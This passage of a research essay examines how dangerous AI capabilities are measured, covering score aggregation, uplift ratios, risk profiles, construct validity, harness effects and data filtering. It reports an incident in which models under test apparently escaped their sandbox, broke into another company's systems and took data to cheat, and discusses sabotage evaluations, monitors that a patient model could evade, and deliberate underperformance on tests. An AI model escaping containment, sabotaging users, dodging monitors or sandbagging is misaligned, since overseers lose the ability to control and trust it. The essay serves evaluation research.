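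Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, since scores contain more information than ranks, but averages have a related weakness. Suppose system A leads system B by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another. If somebody replaces half of the first task's answer key with random answers, A's lead on that task shrinks to about 5 points, and B has the higher average. Zhang and Hardt measured how far irrelevant changes could alter the results of seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that merge ranks. The more the order of the systems differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more such a change could alter the final ranking.

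Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that the theorem allows for every possible set of rankings, while real rankings have structure. Suppose evaluators can order the systems, perhaps by size, so that each measure has a single peak and falls on both sides of it. A majority vote among an odd number of measures then always gives a consistent ranking, and adding a system cannot reverse the order of two existing ones.

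One study checked how often a majority vote among three measures ranked language models consistently, using results from 57 exam subjects. When all three measured accuracy, the vote always gave a consistent order. When one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency, it did so in 81% of cases and produced a cycle in the rest. On formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

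The perfect result is not very impressive, because the accuracy measures differed only in how strictly they matched the wording of an answer. But the contrast makes sense, because rankings merge well when they are based on nearly the same thing. A single ranking for skill at writing exploits may therefore be quite defensible. A ranking for danger would have to combine that skill with persistence over a long intrusion, knowledge of virology and much else, so there is far less reason to expect the separate rankings to merge well.

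### Dangerous in whose hands

The figures of 8% and 22% avoid these problems because they don't come from ranks and no third system can change them. But they apply only to an attacker who leaves all three stages to the system. An experienced intruder could handle the third stage himself and would then succeed 81% of the time with A and 36% with B. B is therefore more dangerous for a beginner to have and A for an expert, so a single score that ignores the attacker's skill can't rank the two systems correctly for both.

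Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for a broader version of this in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is a phishing email, which can read exactly like an ordinary request to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email isn't given. In their view, whether a model is safe depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting, so testing the model alone can't show whether it is safe.

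*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains this with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the money, expertise, materials and access that the actor can use to reach it. A novice starts near the bottom, while a government laboratory already has most of the rungs. AI can add some of the missing rungs but not others. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to somebody who has no centrifuges.

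The guide describes a case from August 2026, in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The work required experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The same models would be valuable to a well-equipped laboratory but would add almost nothing to what a novice could do.

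Danger also depends on defences, which a capable model may strengthen. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The same model is less dangerous if defenders use it to repair their systems before it is released.

Ability can still be a property of the model. A model's skill at finding software flaws stays the same when its targets improve their defences, though it may then be able to do less harm. An official with a measure of that skill would still have to find out what defences are in place and who is using the model. The objection from Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore strong against a single number for danger but much weaker against one for skill at finding software flaws.

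The human attacker also matters less when systems act on their own. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS says they climbed much of the ladder autonomously. For harms of this kind, danger depends on the model, its tools and the target's defences, not on the skill of a human user.

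### The difference a model makes

Where people are involved, evaluators can test the person and the model together. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose harmful capability uplift as a central measure for AI safety. By this they mean how much more harm somebody could do with the help of an advanced model than with search engines and other ordinary tools. They express it as a ratio:

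U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a value of 5 means it makes people five times as capable. The people without AI should still have search engines, documentation and anything else they would normally use, since otherwise the model gets credit for what a web search could do. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third test, in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

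Because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a concern, such as U = 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They also want evaluators to check that results on the harmless tasks used in these trials predict results on similar tasks. Since a trial can take months, they suggest using past trials to learn how uplift relates to benchmark scores, then estimating each new model's uplift from its scores.

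One argument for the ratio U is that it has no unit, so it allows comparisons between very different tasks. But it needs a true zero, which tasks completed per hour have and a quality score may not. If a grader's scale runs from 0 to 10 and AI help raises the average from 2 to 4, then U = 2. If the same grader had numbered the scale from 1 to 11, the average would rise from 3 to 5 and U would be 1.67.

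A ratio also doesn't show how much harm is at stake. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% has an uplift of 5, while one that raises an expert's chance from 20% to 60% has an uplift of 3, yet the second adds a hundred times as many additional successes per attempt. When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable when the task really was impossible before. But U is also infinite if none of 20 people succeed without the model and one of 20 succeeds with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

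The ratio can also change while the model stays the same. Conventional tools improve, and a model that anybody can download today may count as a conventional tool next year. People without the new model would then do better, and its uplift would fall towards 1. This is appropriate when the aim is to decide whether a release makes the world more dangerous than it already is. To track what models can do over time, however, evaluators would need to fix the comparison tools at a certain date.

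### Keeping several numbers

One response is to use a separate scale for each combination of threat and actor, such as network intrusion by a lone beginner or biological weapons work by a trained team. CSIS recommends similar tests, comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. Anthropic's thresholds already do something similar, since the older one concerned people with basic technical backgrounds. Each combination fixes the steps of the attack and the skills of the attacker, so a probability of success has a clear meaning.

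With a separate scale for each combination of threat and actor, five threats and four kinds of actor require 20 scales, each with its own tests and evidence that those tests work. Officials can still decide on release without merging the scales, by refusing any system that exceeds the limit on at least one of them. But they can't say which of two permitted systems is more dangerous overall, and they may overlook the danger of a system that is just under every limit and that several kinds of attacker could use at once.

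A profile keeps a few separate numbers for every model. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that assumes an attacker who has general scientific knowledge but no expertise, and who can reach a model only through its maker's commercial service. Its entries follow the order of the attacker's steps. The first, K, is the model's knowledge of the hazardous field, estimated from multiple-choice questions with item response theory. The second, D, scores from 0 to 100 how well the service resists an automated attacker that pushes harder over several rounds of conversation. The last entry pairs how often the service gives no usable answer to a harmful question with how severe its usable answers are, again out of 100.

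Jin and colleagues refuse to add these up. K is in the units of item response theory, D and severity are points awarded by a judge, and the refusal rate is a proportion. A high K also means more danger, while a high D means less. They do multiply the last two, taking the share of questions answered times the severity of the answers, to get an expected harm per question. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and five of them show what the profile adds. (Knowledge here is the average of the two subjects.)

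| Model | Knowledge | Defence | No usable answer | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.14 | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have about the same amount of knowledge, but their defences are 30 points apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm, although GPT-3.5-Turbo answers every question with milder content, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refuses about a tenth of the questions and gives more harmful answers to the rest. Those refusals would do little to stop an attacker who can ask again, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more useful to him, a difference that can't be seen from expected harm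 alone.

The profile usually can't show which of two models is more dangerous overall. Across all 12 models, one is at least as dangerous as the other on all four numbers in only 8 of the 66 possible pairs, which is about what four unrelated numbers would produce. Newer models tend to know more and also to refuse more, so they look more dangerous on one number and less dangerous on another. Someone choosing between two models will usually have to decide which number matters more.

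The entries also have weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 returned an empty reply in 79% of the turns in the defence test, apparently because a filter between the model and the user removed the text, and the method counts empty replies as refusals. Without the filter, if the model answered the harmful questions that got empty replies as it answered the others, its expected harm would rise from 63.9 to 77.2, above GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Its profile therefore describes the service, including the filter, rather than the model alone. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also scored severity 18 points higher on average than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use its scores to rank models and not as absolute levels of risk. They also set the zero of the knowledge scale at the average of the 12 models, so adding a strong thirteenth would lower every other model's score.

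Another approach starts with the harm and works back to the test. In his talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), the computer scientist David Duvenaud explains why he and a team at Anthropic gave up on separate thresholds for separate skills. They had tried to say that hacking was a worry only when a model had certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability together. Combining these levels "became really a big mess", and they could not defend the result.

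The team instead built tests of whether a model could secretly undermine its users, for example by inserting faults into their code or steering them towards a bad decision. In both of those tests, an overseer looks for anything suspicious, as one would in real use. The team then used the success and detection rates from single interactions to simulate the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and worked backwards to the rates that would be tolerable.

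Suppose that serious harm takes ten successful acts of sabotage, and that a company shuts a model down the first time it catches one. The model succeeds unnoticed in 30% of its attempts, the overseers catch it in 10%, and the rest fail unnoticed. The chance that a success comes before the first capture is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, so the chance of ten successes before a capture is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If the company will accept only a 1% chance of this, and the capture rate stays at 10%, the model's rate of unnoticed success must be no higher than about 17%.

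The resulting threshold has a justification, which few of the others have. Duvenaud acknowledges that the tests are still toy versions and may not measure the hard part of a real attack, such as waiting for the right moment or behaving consistently over a long period. If a model waited for the few occasions when nobody was looking, its chance of being caught would not be a fixed 10%, and the calculation would fail. The threshold also depends on one company's oversight. If the overseers caught 5% of attempts instead of 10%, the limit for the same model would fall from 17% to under 9%.

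## Tests of agreement across test designs

After choosing one or more scales, an evaluator still has to find out whether a system's value reflects its ability or the form of the test. Benchmark designers seldom check this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

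### Two subjects, two test forms

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test score reflects the trait the tester wants to measure or the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines the two, so a high score can come from either. To separate them, a tester needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate every test with every other.

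In this example with invented numbers, evaluators give a large group of systems four tests: a multiple-choice quiz on cyberattacks, a multiple-choice quiz on biology, a set of autonomous cyberattack tasks and a set of autonomous biology tasks. The four tests make six pairs, and each column of the table shows one set of correlations the evaluators might find.

| Pair of tests (invented correlations) | Ability dominates | Test form dominates | General ability dominates |
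|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber quiz and cyber tasks | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Biology quiz and biology tasks | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Cyber quiz and biology quiz | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Cyber tasks and biology tasks | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Cyber quiz and biology tasks | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Biology quiz and cyber tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

The first column supports the measure because the two cyber tests agree well, even though one is a quiz and the other a set of simulated attacks, while the two quizzes agree much less. In the second column, a system that does well on the cyber quiz will probably do well on the biology quiz too, but its cyber quiz score is a poor guide to whether it can carry out an attack. In the third column, all the tests agree, so they measure some ability, but nothing suggests that this ability is particularly related to cyberattacks.

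Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. First, tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Second, they should correlate more highly than tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should correlate more highly than tests that share only a method. Fourth, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses, which can be checked only with at least three traits. The second column fails the third condition but arguably passes the first two, since 0.35 and 0.30 are above zero and above 0.25. An evaluator who reported only that her two cyber tests were positively correlated would have missed this failure.

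Failures of this kind were common in 1959. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other for courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait never correlated above 0.16.

A failure doesn't always mean that the measure is bad, because one tester may count as part of the trait what another counts as part of the method. For example, keeping track of a plan for six hours is part of the ability for someone worried about unaided attacks, but it gets in the way for someone who wants to measure knowledge of software flaws. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore treat traits and methods as equally meaningful and turn the four conditions into statistical tests with margins of error.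 Evaluators would still benefit from defining cyber ability in writing before they see the correlations, because afterwards they could explain away any disagreement as a second ability.

Marsh and colleagues demonstrated their tests on 18,047 school students, whereas AI evaluators have a few dozen systems. If 12 systems show a correlation of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.91, which is compatible with any column of the table. With 53 systems, the interval for the same correlation runs from 0.53 to 0.82.

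Even these intervals are too narrow if the systems are related, as models from one developer usually are. By a common rule of thumb, n systems in families of m are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

unrelated ones, where r is how alike the members of a family are. Forty systems in eight families of five, with r = 0.6, are worth about 12. Testing the same model at several reasoning settings makes the sample look larger but adds little independent evidence.

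### Agreement by subject and by format

The most thorough check so far on language models is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. To allow for related models, they calculated margins of error by resampling whole families.

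For three of the concepts, they asked whether agreement between two benchmarks depended more on a shared concept or on a shared format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key exactly, and free answers judged by another language model. Both mattered, but format mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between judged answers and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished. One benchmark tests refusal by multiple choice, and its ranking of the models was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from the judged refusal benchmarks.

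This looks like the second column of the table, but Desai and colleagues used existing benchmarks, which don't vary format while holding the subject fixed, so a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of format and subject. They also left out any benchmark that takes more than one exchange, so the comparison that matters most for dangerous capabilities, between quizzes and autonomous tasks, is missing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a full matrix for 25 models, but it covers personality traits.

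A cleaner experiment keeps the questions and changes only the format. Desai and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Tam and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, which indicate that switching between multiple choice and free answers can shift scores considerably. Desai and colleagues also compared their own rankings with those of HELM, an older collection of results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples of the expected answer format and Desai and colleagues had not. Only three models appeared in both collections, so these correlations are very rough. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured format for at least some answers, which can be hard for a model to produce.

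An item response model can account for lower scores in a new format by treating the format as harder, so a drop alone is not a failure of agreement. It is a problem when some systems' scores drop more than others', as Jo and Wilson found with rewordings.

### Whether a cyber score adds to a general one

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test comes from a 1936 study of social intelligence. Three parts of the test covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. Their average correlation was 0.28 with one another but 0.36 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no sign that social intelligence was separate from mental alertness.

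A score for dangerous capability could turn out to measure only general capability, in which case an official could save money by using a general capability index instead. Ren and colleagues raised a similar worry about safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). According to Desai and colleagues' summary, they found that models' rankings on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could then report progress on safety when its models had only become more capable.

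Later results from Desai and colleagues support the same conclusion for some concepts. They compared two ways of predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, one assuming a single ability behind two benchmarks and the other assuming a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The two tests of reasoning therefore differed from each other at least as much as reasoning differed from knowledge. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since assuming separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062 for benchmarks of refusal and of excessive refusal.

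BBQ, a well-known benchmark, is meant to measure social bias. In one example, a model is asked which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the passage doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

None of these labels is cyberattack or biological weapons, so the question remains open for the abilities that thresholds mention. The calculation is simple, though. If two cyber tests A and B correlate with each other and with a general index G, the correlation that remains after removing G is

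(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

If the cyber tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with the index, removing general ability leaves a correlation of only 0.28 between the tests. Even with 53 unrelated systems, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from 0.01 to 0.51, so evaluators could barely distinguish it from zero. If each test instead correlated at 0.60 with the index, the remaining correlation would be 0.69, and the case for a separate cyber ability would be strong. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove general ability this way.

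A remainder near zero would still not justify dropping the cyber test. Height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but height is not a measure of vocabulary. Cyber ability and general ability may likewise rise together because developers currently improve their models at most things at once. If a company trained a model mainly to attack software, a general index could underestimate that model's cyber ability.

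### The same meaning for every model family

A cyber test could pass all of these checks and still favour one developer's models. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out, and psychologists test it in three steps. In the simplest version, each group of test-takers has its own line for each test:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The groups here would be model families. The first step is to check whether the same tests reflect the same abilities in each family. This check fails if simulated break-ins reflect the same ability as the cyber quiz in one family, but the same ability as general office tasks in another. Comparing the two families' cyber scores would then make no sense.

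The second step asks whether the loadings are equal, so that one more unit of ability raises the score by the same amount in each group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, explains that equal loadings let researchers compare groups on how a quantity varies and what it is related to, but not yet on its level. For instance, an evaluator could compare how much two families had progressed without knowing which was ahead.

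Capability thresholds need the third step, equal intercepts. Suppose two model families have a loading of 15 on an exploit-writing test, but one has an intercept of 20 and the other 30, perhaps because its developer trained on tasks of that format. At an ability of 2, the first family scores 50 and the second 60. The second family therefore reaches a threshold of 60 at an ability of 2, and the first only at about 2.7. In the results from Epoch's index, Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified while some Gemini models fell short, which is the pattern unequal intercepts would produce.

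To run the test, an analyst fits the lines separately for each family, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and checks how much the fit worsens at each step. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about young children's teeth, uses the common limits that a step passes if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. It adds that researchers disagree on the best limits.

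They were also not designed for groups as small as a model family. With six tests and one ability, the analyst has to estimate six loadings, six intercepts and six error variances for each family. A family of ten systems supplies only 60 scores, and because the systems are closely related, those scores carry less information than 60 independent ones would.

Differential item functioning applies the same idea to a single task. The analyst matches systems from two families on ability and checks whether they succeed at the task equally often. If 70% of matched systems succeed in one family and 50% in the other, the task favours the first. But the analyst needs about 90 systems per family to detect a gap that large four times out of five, and no developer has released that many frontier models.

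Evaluators can partly make up for this by running each system many times on a bundle of similar tasks. This can show convincingly that five existing models from one company have an advantage over five equally able ones from another, but not whether the companies' next models will differ in the same way.

Matching models on ability is also difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a benchmark in different languages. It avoids the standard method because a model's language affects its overall performance, which leaves no neutral measure of ability to match on. Instead, it checks whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty and other properties across languages. Model families pose a similar problem if half the tasks favour one family, because the estimated abilities will already include that advantage. The paper also says that,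 to its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically tested language-model benchmarks for invariance across languages. Invariance across model families seems to have received no more attention.

### How much of a score comes from the harness

Researchers use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much each part of an evaluation contributes to differences in scores. The parts might be the system, the tasks, the test design and the harness. Researchers pay special attention to combinations of parts, because a harness that suits one system and hampers another can change how the systems rank, while a task that is equally hard for every system does not.

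A simplified formula for how reliably an evaluation ranks models is

R = M / (M + MD/d + MH/h + E/t)

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MD is the variance due to some models doing relatively better in some test designs, and MH is the same for harnesses. E is the variance due to particular tasks and chance. The evaluation uses d designs, h harnesses and t tasks. R ranges from 0 to 1.

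If M = 1, MD = 0.6, MH = 0.4 and E = 5 (again invented values), R is 0.48 with one design, one harness and 50 tasks. Writing another 450 tasks raises R only to 0.50. Spreading the original 50 tasks over two designs and three harnesses instead raises it to 0.65. A measure fails this test if MD or MH is large compared with M, because its ranking would change with the next design or harness.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness were reliable, with R between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone were less reliable, with R between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised R by at most about 0.10. For ranking models across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of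 one was projected to raise R from 0.44 to 0.75.

These are rough estimates, since nine of the benchmarks used only two or three harnesses each. One of them, a set of competitive programming problems, used two harnesses to test 13 models, but only one model ran in both.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran each of five open models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best for every model and kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, Google's Gemma model scored 49% in one harness and 77% in another. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the model gave any answer than in how good its answers were. A low score on a cyberattack test could likewise result from the harness stopping too early rather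 than from a lack of skill.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point difference between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025. The model scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Small experiments can exaggerate such differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but that was four tasks out of 15. Rerunning a Claude model with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks.

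The largest recent example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two results. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

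The harness can't solve puzzles without a model, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. If a capability is what a system would reliably do under good conditions, the 99.9% figure describes Astra's capability better, provided the extra features only help it remember and don't supply any of the solution. An official worried about attackers should also look at the higher figure, since they will use the best harness they can get.

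The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with rival models that ran in the Standard harness, which is how the foundation uses it. But the comparison may still be unfair if the Standard harness lowers some models' scores more than others'. Two results for one model can't show whether it does, so the foundation would have to run several companies' models both in the Standard harness and in harnesses built for them. If all of them gained about equally on the ability scale, their ranking would hold, and the custom harnesses would only have made the test easier. If Astra gained much more than the others, the ranking would depend on the harness.

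A threshold is more sensitive to the choice of harness than a ranking is. A harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change R, because the models stay in the same order, but it can still push a model's score over a regulator's limit. A rule that sets a score threshold therefore also has to specify the harness, or how much effort evaluators must put into finding a good one.

The judge that marks free-form answers is another source of variation. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a single-author preprint, Anand (2026) had nine language models mark answers from 42 systems. With a single judge and a generic marking scheme, R on the popular benchmark MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60, however many questions there were. This ceiling depended on the marking method. It rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of awarding points, though they also favoured whichever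 answer came first.

Anand's data also show that such a study needs many systems. Tens of thousands of judgements were enough to estimate the errors precisely, but the 42 systems were only 14 models with three prompts each, which left M so uncertain that its interval was wider than the estimate. Restricting the comparison to ten current frontier models cut the share of variation due to differences between systems to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of questions. A measure that looks reliable on a sample of old and new models may therefore fail to separate the few that a regulator cares about.

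### Predicting a test of a new design

The most direct check is to predict the results of a test that was not used to build the measure. Kearns did this for groups of multiple-choice tasks, and Zhou and colleagues did it for whole benchmarks of text questions. Neither study used results on written questions to predict performance on long autonomous work.

Evaluators might estimate the cyberattack abilities of 25 AI systems from quizzes and capture-the-flag tasks, then predict their results on simulated break-ins to a company network. If they didn't know how hard the break-ins were, they would use the results of five systems to estimate the difficulty, then predict the results of the other 20. If they had a formula for calculating difficulty from features of the task, they could predict all 25 results, which would be a stricter check.

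Evaluators should publish the pass mark before anyone runs the new tasks, because it is easy to find some sense in which a prediction was roughly right. One reasonable mark is based on how many of the 20 systems' actual scores fall within their predicted 90% intervals. If the measure is sound, each interval has a 90% chance of containing the actual score, so about 18 should do so. The evaluators could announce that the measure passes with 16 or more. A sound measure would then fail about 4% of the time, and a poor one, whose intervals contained the actual score only 70% of the time, would pass about 24% of the time. Both error rates are optimistic, because the systems are related and so provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. Testing more systems would help.

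Wide intervals make this standard too easy to meet, since a prediction of "between 5% and 95%" is nearly always right. The measure should therefore also have to predict better than simpler alternatives, such as a general index, training compute or the average score on the old tests. Hardy and colleagues compare their ability estimates with average accuracy as predictors of results on four benchmarks left out of the analysis. A cyber measure that predicts break-ins no better than a general index does has failed as a measure of cyber ability, even if its predictions are good.

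The errors also need to be checked separately for each model family. If predictions are 15 points too high for one company's models and 15 points too low for another's, the average error is zero even though the measure is biased for both groups. Models that score below their predictions only on realistic tests may lack a skill that quizzes don't require, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might also produce this pattern deliberately.

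The held-out group should include the newest and strongest systems, because thresholds apply to models more capable than any before them. A measure that predicts well for last year's models could still be inaccurate for the next one.

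## Tests against known abilities and real outcomes

All the checks described so far compare one test with another, so they can miss an error that the tests share. For example, a cyber quiz and a set of simulated attacks might agree only because both use published security flaws that were in the systems' training data. To catch this kind of error, evaluators can run the tests on systems whose ability they have set themselves, or they can look at what happens when people and AI systems attempt real work.

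A measure can pass one of these checks and fail the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark that responds to a meaningful change in a system can be useful even if it is unsuitable as a general measure of capability. For example, a cybersecurity score might rise reliably as a model learns more about software flaws, but poorly predict whether the model can break into a bank's network.

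### Changing what a model has learned

Suppose researchers train four copies of a model that differ only in how much text about software security they read: none, a third, two thirds or all of it. Each copy then takes a quiz, a set of capture-the-flag tasks and a set of simulated break-ins. In every type of test, cyber ability should rise with the amount of security text, while unrelated knowledge, such as contract law, should stay the same. If the copies score 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on the ability scale in both the quiz and the break-ins, the measure has passed a demanding test. If they instead score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the break-ins, the quiz is measuring knowledge that the copies mostly can't use.

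It is harder to say how far the estimates should rise, because the researchers control the amount of text and not the ability itself. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a helpful unit, the computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same ability. They removed medical text, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual words, an ordinary model could match their largest model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The fraction was about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead.

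Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on two sets of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Models trained without medical text scored at about chance, while their scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. When these models wrote free-form answers to common health questions, another language model rated the answers about a tenth as correct as those of an ordinary model.

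The removal therefore affected results on all three test designs, which is good evidence that they measure something to do with medical ability. It is unclear whether it affected them equally, because a model that already scores at chance on multiple choice can't fall any further. Removing different amounts of text would avoid this problem. Rathi and Radford did this, removing between 3% and 50% of all the training text, but they used smaller models and measured only how well the models predicted text. In early trials, small models had done too badly on the medical questions for filtering to make a visible difference. Text prediction is also the measure most directly tied to the filtering, which stops a model from learning to predict the same words that the test scores.

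In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and a subject closer to the real danger. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they took models trained on the unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a later round of training meant to disrupt a model's processing of a chosen topic. They tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

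Which method appeared to leave less biology knowledge depended on the test design. When the models could see four possible answers, the circuit-broken models did slightly worse than the filtered ones. But the filtered models did worse, scoring at about chance, when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

Guessing may explain some of the disagreement between the two designs. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their ordinary model scored only about 50%, so its score alone was weak evidence that it knew any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the two designs still disagreed on the remaining questions.

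In further experiments, circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology knowledge after some more training on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, while filtered models did not. Circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without removing it. A researcher who had used circuit-broken models as examples of low ability would have wrongly concluded that a good measure was faulty when it detected the hidden knowledge. Filtered models, however, did well when given a passage containing the answer, while circuit-broken models did not. A test that allowed web searches could therefore make the filtered models look more capable.

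Researchers who want to set a model's level of ability also have to specify the conditions under which the model should lack that ability. One way is to measure how much further training or computing power it takes to restore it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) varies both model size and filter strength, and measures the computing power needed to recover the lost ability. A series of models with known recovery requirements would provide good reference points for a new measure, although researchers still need some test to tell when the ability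 has returned.

### Hiding an ability and recovering it

Some AI systems can deliberately underperform on tests, and others fail unintentionally, for example because the prompt is unsuitable. Evaluators need to know how much of a hidden ability their methods would miss. They can find out by testing those methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models. They trained each one to do its best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password revealed what the model could really do, and the researchers then tried to recover that performance without it. A recovery rate compares the results:

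recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

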